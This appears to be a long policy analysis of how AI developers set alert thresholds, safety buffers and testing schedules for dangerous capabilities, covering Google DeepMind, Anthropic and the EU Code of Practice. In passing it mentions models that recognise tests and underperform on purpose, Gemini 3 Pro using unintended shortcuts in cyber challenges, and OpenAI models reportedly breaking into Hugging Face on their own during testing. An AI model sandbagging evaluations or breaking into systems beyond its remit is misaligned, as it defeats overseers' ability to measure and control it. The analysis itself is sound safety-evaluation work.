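The formula also assumes that scores grow linearly, but the institute found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, scores rise by 41% in four months, so a model scoring 57 today would reach 80 by the end of the period. After the noise allowance, the threshold would be 50.

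A standard error of 4 points requires about 140 independent tasks at a pass rate of 65%. With only 12 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of nearly 14 points and an alert threshold of about 49. A team with a small probe therefore has to accept either a low threshold or a high chance of a miss.

Allowing for random noise does not account for a model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose, because its scores would be too low in every round. The Gemini 4 Argon report discusses this possibility under the heading of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

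### A sudden gain of 30 points

If the model at 60 gains 30 points at once, it reaches 90, well past both the alert threshold and the critical level, and the team has no time to prepare. Before the gain, it had a 9% chance of raising an alarm. Any model with a true score between 50 and 65 could pass both levels in the same way, though the alert threshold implies that it is months away from danger.

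A buffer large enough for such a jump would put the alert threshold at 80 − 30 − 8 − 6.6, or about 35. At ordinary growth, a model would then spend nearly two years above the threshold before it reached the critical level, which is too long for the alarm to help a team decide when to act.

Gains of this size do occur between model generations. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hardest cyber challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, a gain of 42 percentage points.

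When the jump comes from a new model, the developer can assess it before release, wait until the safeguards are ready, or release the model in stages. At the end of September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to selected defenders in its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Four weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* and called its cybersecurity capabilities state-of-the-art. A team that tested only every three months could have missed the jump between the two models, so teams have to test with each release as well as at fixed intervals. Google DeepMind says it tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump.

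A jump after release is harder to handle because the model is already in use. A better harness can add 30 points to an unchanged model's score, as happened on ARC-AGI-3, and the developer may learn of the gain only after others have used it. The best protection is to find the gain before they do. The framework calls for evaluations with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that they cover the systems people are likely to build around the model. If the team's own harness already provides 25 of the 30 points, the buffer has to cover only the other 5.

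### The alarms in cyber and CBRN

Google's models have reached alert thresholds in two domains.

| Model | Domain | Result | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber | Alert threshold reached | Critical level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber | Alert threshold reached | Critical level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CBRN | Alert threshold reached | At first could not rule out the critical level, later did |
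| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 on a harder set | Critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cyber | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | Critical level not reached |

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had two critical levels for cyberattacks, one for autonomous attacks and one for help to human attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that neither level had been reached, but that the alert threshold for help to human attackers had been crossed.

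The 12 hard challenges each test one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 it solved. The experts read the transcripts and judged that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, so they counted both as solved, which is the cautious choice in a safety test.

The scoring rule is less satisfactory because a challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the company made between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the challenge. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. A change in the number of attempts can therefore look like a change in ability, so the company should publish the number of attempts for each model.

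For the harder set, Google built 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, and the company took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. The result supports that conclusion, but 13 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 21% on attacks of this kind. A score that counts only complete attacks would also stay at zero if a model improved from completing one of five stages to completing four.

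Scores are therefore almost at the maximum on the older set and at the minimum on the newer one, so neither set can show how fast the ability is growing, and the safety buffer depends on that growth rate. Counting completed stages would give a mid-range score and a growth rate to put into the formula.

Since the first cyber alarm, the company has kept its cyber safeguards in place and run extra tests on later models. It found both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash below the critical level. The extra tests are necessary because once one model has passed the alert threshold, the next may reach the critical level. The cyber alarm has been on for several models in a row, so it no longer distinguishes between them. A second alert threshold on the harder set, at the first complete attack or at a certain number of stages, would restore some warning.

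The Gemini models have stayed below Google DeepMind's alert threshold for AI research, but it is hard to tell by how much. RE-Bench scores compare a model's work with a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, which the company described as "substantially below the alert threshold". Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, and the company said only that it was below the threshold. At that pace, scores would rise by about another 0.3 in four months, so the alert threshold should be at least 0.3 below the critical level, before any allowance for noise. Readers could check this if the company published both levels as numbers.

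### Moving the threshold after an alarm

Version 3.1 allows the company to respond to an alarm by updating the alert threshold, provided the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. In practice, such an update would nearly always raise the threshold.

The second condition fits poorly with the framework's glossary, which places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. A model that reaches such a threshold can be far from the critical level only if the threshold was too low or the test result was a fluke. In the worked example, though, a correct threshold often triggers an alarm six or more months early. A team that retests the model, finds a true score of 60 and raises the threshold would remove the allowance that limits misses to 5%. If it raised the threshold by 8 points, to 73.4, the chance of missing a model at 72 would rise from 5%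 to 64%. A second 8-point increase would put the alert threshold above the critical level.

Under the formula, a team can justify a higher threshold by testing more, because this reduces the buffer it needs. If the team starts testing every month, the threshold can go up to 69.4. If it also uses four times as many tasks, which halves the standard error, the threshold can go up to 72.7. The threshold also rises if the team decides that the critical level corresponds to a higher score. If the experts place that level at 95 instead of 80, the threshold rises by 15 points without any extra tests, and outsiders have little means of checking the decision.

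Sometimes that decision is right. The first threshold for a new danger is largely a guess about how test scores relate to real harm, and later evidence can show it was wrong. If a model solves 11 of 12 separate exercises but can't complete one realistic attack, that is good evidence that the exercises were too easy. The dangerous level can also shift because of changes outside the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, notes that many cyber abilities help defenders too, and developers have to weigh that benefit. If defenders use AI to repair their systems faster, the same model may do less harm a year later. And staff who see repeated alarms lead to nothing will probably stop taking them seriously.

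The strongest reason to fix thresholds in advance is that reviews prompted by alarms correct only the thresholds that are too low. Suppose the right threshold is 65, and two teams set theirs at 57 and 73. The first team gets an early alarm, reviews its threshold and raises it to 65. The second gets no early alarm, so it has no reason to review its threshold. The average is now 69, which is 4 points too high, even though both teams acted in good faith. A developer also has an interest in the outcome. Its judgement that the risk is acceptable can depend on its competitors, because the framework lets it consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public.

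Such a change is hard to judge from outside, as the CBRN alarm shows. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 of the framework in September and wrote that it had sharpened its definitions of the critical levels. In November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold "under the updated FSF", which it called better calibrated to real-world harm.

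The alarm stopped because the company changed how it related abilities in biology to harm, not because the models had become weaker. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and about as well on a virology troubleshooting test. The company had some evidence for the change. In its own further analysis, it had found Deep Think below the critical level, and external testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time for people who already had technical training. The company also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

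Google DeepMind was open about the change of framework and kept its CBRN safeguards in place, so the new definition probably had little immediate effect on safety. It also set the definition two months before it reported the results for Gemini 3 Pro, though that model was presumably well into development by then. In April 2026 it added a tracked level for CBRN, which restores a kind of early trigger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes tracked levels as a way to start proportionate safeguards before a critical level. Still, the company did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold, which would have been the most useful fact for an outsider.

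If a developer fixed the procedure for changing a threshold before seeing any results, it could keep the benefits of recalibration and avoid most of the danger. It would publish the formula and its inputs and review them on set dates, whether or not there had been an alarm. Version 3.1 already allows changes in the other direction, since the company may adjust thresholds or test more often if progress outruns the buffer. Scheduled reviews would ensure that someone checks whether it has.

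A new threshold should apply only to later models, and the developer should report the next few models against both the old and new thresholds. In the worked example, a score of 67 has triggered an alarm, so that model gets the full response. The team may then decide to test monthly with a larger probe and move the threshold to 72.7, but only once the monthly tests are running. If the reason for the change is a higher critical level, someone outside the company should review the evidence first.

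## Test intervals in company policies and the EU code

A company that tests its models less often needs a larger safety buffer. Some rules require a test after a fixed time, while others require one when the model has improved by a certain amount.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It also promised to test them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

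Anthropic defined effective compute, a measure of a model's ability, as roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train the model without any improvements in technique. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Efficiency is hard to observe directly, so Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from the model's performance, for example from how well it predicts text that wasn't in its training data.

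The company aimed for a sixfold buffer between the alarm threshold and the dangerous level. A model that just avoided the alarm could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level. This margin left some time to run the tests while training continued.

How much time the buffer gives depends on the speed of progress. In a footnote to the next major version of the policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. More computing power contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and improvements after pre-training an informally estimated 3. At that rate, fourfold growth takes 4.7 months and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about six weeks. The three-month test would usually come first, after about 2.4-fold growth, leaving three months before the buffer runs out.

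The 2023 policy also covered models already in use. If better elicitation enabled one to pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases.

### Why the interval doubled

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days behind schedule. The delay was minor, but the page also lists two more serious problems. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal at the time.

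Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the interval from three months to six. The company explained that the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Under the new rule, Anthropic first ran a preliminary check, then did a full assessment only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar months because it had no way to measure their effect.

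The reason is sound, since a rushed test tends to make a model look less capable than it is. But the longer interval also allows more progress between assessments. At the average rates above, more compute and better algorithms raise effective compute 3.4-fold in six months, which is not enough to trigger the fourfold rule. Improvements after pre-training add another factor of 1.7, bringing the total to 5.9, so a model could use up almost all of the old buffer before its next full assessment began. The assessment itself would ideally take no more than about a month.

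Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision because it thought the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It replaced the number with informal forecasts of how much a model would improve before the next round of tests. But a company that can't measure its buffer has more reason to test often. In the 2024 policy, Anthropic also promised to make the preliminary checks "routinely" but set no interval for them.

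Google DeepMind chose similar numbers for the first version of its framework in 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its buffer was the same size as its interval, so a model just below the alarm threshold in one round could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to run the tests or prepare safeguards. Anthropic's spare factor of 1.5 was small, but it left some time for both.

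Neither compute rule helps much after release. A better harness doesn't change the model's training, so a rule that tracks training progress won't trigger a new test. The calendar rule mattered more for models already in use.

### From test intervals to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a schedule for reports instead of tests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the capabilities and safeguards of all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, along with the overall level of risk.

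Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research, for which the company also has a measure of accelerating progress.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed those of all models" it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

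Neither condition includes a number like the old factor of four. They also don't clearly cover a deployed model that improves without a new release, for example because someone builds a better harness. That gain would go unreported until the next regular report. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a gain just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic may well test its models more often than it reports on them, but the policy doesn't commit it to any testing interval.

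The company says it rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. Any alarm with an expensive response has this problem.

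Williams and Freund largely accept these arguments and prefer an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They also note that the policy no longer mentions cyber operations, so a gain in hacking ability is not by itself a listed reason for an extra analysis. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has since gained the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. That answers part of their criticism, but outsiders still can't easily tell when a model is "significantly" more capable.

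### Trigger points in the EU code

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced in English in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, combines tests after a change with a six-month limit.

A company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

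Throughout the model's life, the company also runs "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The Code suggests defining these points by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances", which include the tools and computing power available to a model. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations, so a 50-task probe would presumably qualify. Their results can lead to a broader or full assessment, but the Code sets no control limit, so each company has to decide how high a result must be to trigger one.

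After release, the company must monitor what the model can do. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties and searches of software repositories and known malware. The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. These evaluators could find capability gains that a fixed harness would miss.

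The company's Model Report explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The company must also update this report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the explanation "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in capability from "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", and a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods. Together, these examples seem to cover a better harness for an unchanged model more clearly than Anthropic's two conditions do.

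If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. In other cases, it should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

For its most capable models, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update in any of three situations:

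- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

The first exception is the hardest to justify, because a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nothing has changed. One round of a 50-task probe with an alarm limit of 32 misses a 10-point rise about two times in three. An equivalence test on about 1,100 paired tasks would be more convincing, but it would rule out a change only for the harness used in the test.

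The Code also requires a safety margin. It doesn't specify the size, but the margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could easily account for historical accuracy by recording how much improvement it expected between tests and widening the margin whenever capabilities improved faster than expected.

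Words such as "materially" and "appropriate" leave much to the companies' judgment. But the AI Office receives both the framework and the reports, so at least one outside body can question a badly chosen trigger.

### When a test misses the danger

A test run on schedule can still miss a dangerous ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger each one can detect. Each part of the scale has a detection rate r, which is higher where there are more or better tests.

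The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests above the model's true level never detect danger, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the rate r is constant, the chance that the estimate is at least g levels too low is e^(−rg). When the model's true level is well above the bottom of the scale, the average shortfall is 1/r, which is half a level when r is 2 and two levels when r is 0.5.

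In the paper's examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and AI systems advance by one level per period. The table shows the chance that evaluators fail to detect the crossing before level 10, and the average lag when they do detect it. The first two rows match the paper's results. The last row is calculated from the same formula, with rates of 2 and 0.5 for good testing and 0.1 for poor testing.

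| Where testing is good | Rate of 2: missed | Rate of 2: average lag | Rate of 0.5: missed | Rate of 0.5: average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scale | almost 0% | 0.5 periods | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| Only up to level 6 | 9% | 0.5 periods | 41% | 1.3 periods |
| Only above level 6 | almost 0% | 1.4 periods | 12% | 2.2 periods |

Good tests that stop just above the threshold can miss the crossing altogether. The shorter lag of 1.3 periods in the second row is not an improvement, because it excludes the 41% of crossings that the tests never detect.

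Testing heavily only above the danger level has a different drawback: evaluators will almost certainly find the danger eventually, but a system that looked harmless will suddenly seem dangerous, and nobody will have prepared safeguards. When a system reaches the threshold at level 5, the evaluators' average estimate is only 1.1. Their chance of detecting the crossing is about 10% by level 6 and, at the higher rate, rises to 88% by level 7.

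Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near current ability levels and tests for more severe dangers. Google DeepMind's cyber tests had this kind of gap between their easier and harder sets.

The numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers found it hard to infer detection rates from published evaluations and real dangers don't fit on a single scale. The numbers also rest on the assumption that a test which has missed an ability will keep missing it until someone changes the test. In practice, results on borderline tasks do change when a test is repeated, so repetition helps somewhat, but it can't make up for a missing kind of test. This supports Anthropic's preference in 2024 for better tests over more frequent ones.

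### A gain halfway between quarterly tests

Suppose a developer starts a full assessment every 13 weeks, and each one takes four weeks. If the model's pass rate on the 50-task probe rises from 50% to 60% midway between two starts, the next assessment begins 6.5 weeks later, and the developer has the result 10.5 weeks after the rise.

The table compares this calendar rule with three triggers, assuming that a full assessment always detects the gain. The times are averages. The probes use a fixed harness and the CUSUM from the MarginLab example.

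| What starts the full assessment | Gain from a planned update | Gain from an unannounced change to the model | Gain from a better harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarterly date | 10.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
| Any planned update | result before release | no test | no test |
| An alarm on a weekly probe | 9.5 weeks | 9.5 weeks | no test |
| An alarm on a daily probe | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | no test |

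The weekly probe saves only one week because the CUSUM takes about six rounds to detect a 10-point rise, and by then the quarterly assessment is almost due. It does better with a 20-point rise, where the result would arrive after about six weeks. A daily probe is much faster but would cost about $9,000 to $14,000 a quarter at MarginLab's prices. Tracking log probabilities could detect many unannounced weight changes within about a day, for a few cents.

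A developer needs to test both before each planned update and every quarter, because only the pre-update test produces a result before customers get the stronger model, and only the quarterly rule leads to a test of the better harness. Even then, the evaluators have to know about that harness and use it, so the developer should also start an assessment whenever it learns of a much stronger one.

The calendar rule is slow when an assessment misses the gain. With a power of 80%, one gain in five would go undetected for at least another quarter, making the delay at least 23.5 weeks in total. With assessments every six months, a gain halfway between them would take 17 weeks to detect even with a perfect test. However, anyone can check whether a company has met a deadline. Anthropic could identify its three-day delay because the policy gave a number of months. Showing that a company had wrongly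 judged a model not to be "significantly more capable" would be much harder.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

In July 2026, some outside evaluators said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. The article relies on a few interviews, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

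A company can meet its schedule this way and still learn little. If the usage limit determines how many tasks evaluators can run, cutting their time from three weeks to five days means they can run only about a quarter as many, which doubles the standard error. In the earlier safety buffer example, this would lower the alert threshold from 65 to 59. A developer that kept it at 65 would miss dangerous models more often.

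Harder tests are also becoming very expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked to build a more difficult version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 of them would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it. In the detection model, this means testing is likely to be weakest at the highest capability levels.

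Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says outside evaluators get short deadlines and limited access because companies don't have to let them test their models. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can't easily insist on more time. The EU Code's access rules might help with models already on the market.

Some evaluators want testing to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late because a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. That July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, which supports his argument.

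Developers' own teams are also short of time. When Anthropic allowed its Risk Reports to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, it said this would spare report writers from adding very recent changes at short notice. Small automated probes are much easier to run on time, so a developer could realistically promise to run them every week. The full assessments that should follow an alarm are harder to schedule because they need experts, new tasks and several weeks of access to the model.

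## Anthropic's measure of accelerating progress

Anthropic also tracks how fast its AI improves from one model to the next. If AI takes over much of the research that produces new AI, other dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a safety buffer allows for. An alarm on the rate of progress needs scores from several models, because a rate can't be calculated from one score.

### The doubling condition

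Anthropic's policy, which sets the schedule for its Risk Reports, also contains a threshold for automated research. Models would meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also meet it through a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as in the fastest earlier period without much help from AI. That earlier period has to cover at least three model generations.
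- It is plausible that the doubling is due in substantial part to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff or computing power.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The comparison with the fastest earlier period prevents an alarm when progress is only recovering from a slowdown. If progress on some index had averaged 14 points a year overall but 18 over the fastest three generations, the condition would require 36 points a year instead of 28.

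Meeting the condition would be expensive because Anthropic would have to log all its important AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and complete ambitious security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers.

### One scale for all models and benchmarks

No single benchmark can measure a rate of progress for long, because models soon reach the top of it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can join many benchmarks into one scale even if no model has taken all of them. In its usual form, a model with capability C has this expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

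score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A computer fits the values for all models and benchmarks together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the recorded ones.

Suppose a is 0.2. On a benchmark with difficulty 140, a model at 145 scores 73% and a model at 150 scores 88%. On a benchmark with difficulty 150, the same two models score 27% and 50%. The percentages differ, but both pairs of scores imply the same 5-point gap between the models.

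The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the company's own version, the AECI, in April. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scale is arbitrary, so Anthropic fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130. Only a few models and tests link the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

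### From scores to a slope ratio

Anthropic plots the best configuration of each of its models by date, leaving out models that did not advance its frontier. It then fits a two-piece line that bends at a chosen model, called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

In an invented example, four models score 130, 137, 144 and 151 at months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and a fifth, the newest, scores 159 at month 21. The table gives the least-squares fit for two breakpoints.

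| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 14.0 points a year | 32.0 points a year | 2.3 |
| Month 12 | 13.4 points a year | 19.0 points a year | 1.4 |

The same five scores therefore show either more than a doubling or a modest rise, depending on the breakpoint. If the newest model had scored 157 instead of 159, the ratio at the later breakpoint would be 1.7.

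For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint, and the ratio of growth after the breakpoint to growth before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends on one new model, released two months after Opus 4.6.

Most of the spread comes from simple arithmetic. Anthropic later fitted a straight line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If the pace changed t years before the newest model, the ratio is roughly

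1 + gap/(slope × t).

This gives 3.6 when t is two months and 2.1 when t is four and a half months, the time since Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the line would have risen and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have been 1.8, so the release date can determine whether there is an alarm.

Under this formula, a single jump can also look like an acceleration for months. A gain of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress at the old rate, so the ratio stays above 2 for about five months after the breakpoint, even if every later model improves at the old rate. It then falls below 2, although progress has not slowed.

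### How stable the ratio is

Anthropic computes its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars probably understate the uncertainty, because the samples share most of their benchmarks and so produce similar results. For a simple average, the spread among 80% samples is half the standard error for a fresh set of benchmarks.

The company also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. In its conclusion, however, it wrote that the size of the bend varies significantly with such changes. Both can be true if the bend was upward each time but its size changed.

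Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis. It went back to each earlier release date and refitted the index with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was released. This is a sensible way to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the card gives no figures from it. The history is also short. Fitting the first trend line takes perhaps three of the eight models, which leaves about five that could have raised a false alarm. Zero false alarms in five would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 45% per model.

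We can instead calculate the rate for an invented company. Its first eight frontier models appear three months apart and improve by 14 points a year, and the ninth continues that trend. Each model's score varies independently around the trend, and the breakpoint is the eighth model. The table shows how often the ratio would reach 2 even though the pace of improvement had not changed.

| Wait for the ninth model | Scatter of 1 point | Scatter of 2 points |
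|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4% | 18% |
| 3 months | 0.5% | 10% |
| 6 months | almost 0% | 1% |

The published intervals for recent models correspond to standard errors of about 2 points. All the models share part of that error, and the shared part cancels in a trend, so the real scatter may be smaller. Mythos Preview arrived after two months, when the ratio is noisiest. Counting an alarm at any of the last three breakpoints would raise the 10% figure to at most 13%.

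Moving the breakpoint back to the sixth model leaves three later ones and cuts the false-alarm rate to about 1%, with a scatter of 2 points. But the company must then wait nine months after a change for those three models. The company would also miss many real changes. If the pace exactly doubles, the estimated ratio is below 2 about half the time, because errors are as likely to lower it as to raise it.

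The shortage of hard benchmarks is a further problem, and more models would not solve it. On a benchmark with difficulty 140, a model that improves from 160 to 165 raises its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain of about one task in a hundred. On a benchmark with difficulty 160, its score would rise from 50% to 73%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview. The problem has continued since. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

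The interval for a later model, Mythos 5.1, shows this effect. The model scores 162.0, and the interval extends from 3.8 points below that score to 7.0 points above it. The upper bound is therefore looser than the lower one, although a safety team has more reason to worry that a model is stronger than its score indicates than that it is weaker.

### Why Anthropic decided the condition was not met

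Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated. It treats the slope only as a starting point, since more staff or compute could also steepen it. The company decided that Mythos Preview did not meet the condition because AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews with its own researchers behind the advances, who said that the models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic admits that this is also the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public, because the research is sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The interviews are better evidence about the source of the advances than about the overall pace, because researchers usually know whether an idea was theirs but are less likely to know how many weeks they saved because a model wrote their code.

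Anthropic also argued that any speed-up in the slope up to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and that nobody had yet observed what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. That is correct, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview won't speed up progress, because the measure can detect a model's effect only one generation later at the earliest. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic *expects* as well as one it observes, and judging whether to expect one requires a different kind of evidence.

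Some of that evidence came from a survey in which technical staff estimated their productivity with Mythos Preview relative to working without AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Because research also needs computing power for experiments, Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what staff reported.

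If the rate of progress grows as productivity to the power k, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles it, then k is 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. If k were 0.4, the factor would be 1.7, and a productivity gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double the rate. The argument depends on this exponent, which nobody has measured well. The survey figure is less of a worry for Anthropic's conclusion, because METR later suspected that staff had overestimated their gains, and if they had, the true speed-up was even smaller.

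Finally, early reports of major discoveries by the model proved overstated when Anthropic followed them up. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is useful evidence against a sudden leap, but Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had claimed. Many small time savings could also speed up research even if the model made no discoveries of its own.

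Anthropic called these reasons independent, although the interviews and the follow-ups both rely on the accounts of its own staff. It based its decision mainly on the judgement, from daily use, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, rather than on these reasons. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

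### The models after Mythos Preview

If the jump had started a lasting acceleration, the next models should have risen further and further above the old line. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was only 1.0 point above that line. Model size could explain a single jump, since Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of models larger than Opus, and the smaller models can continue as before. But nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with Opus 4.7.

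The table gives the scores Anthropic published when each later model appeared, and the June rescore for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying models as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards.

| Model | AECI (95% interval) | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | above the old line |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | no further acceleration |
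| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | no further change, but "not conclusive" |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | a one-time upward shift |

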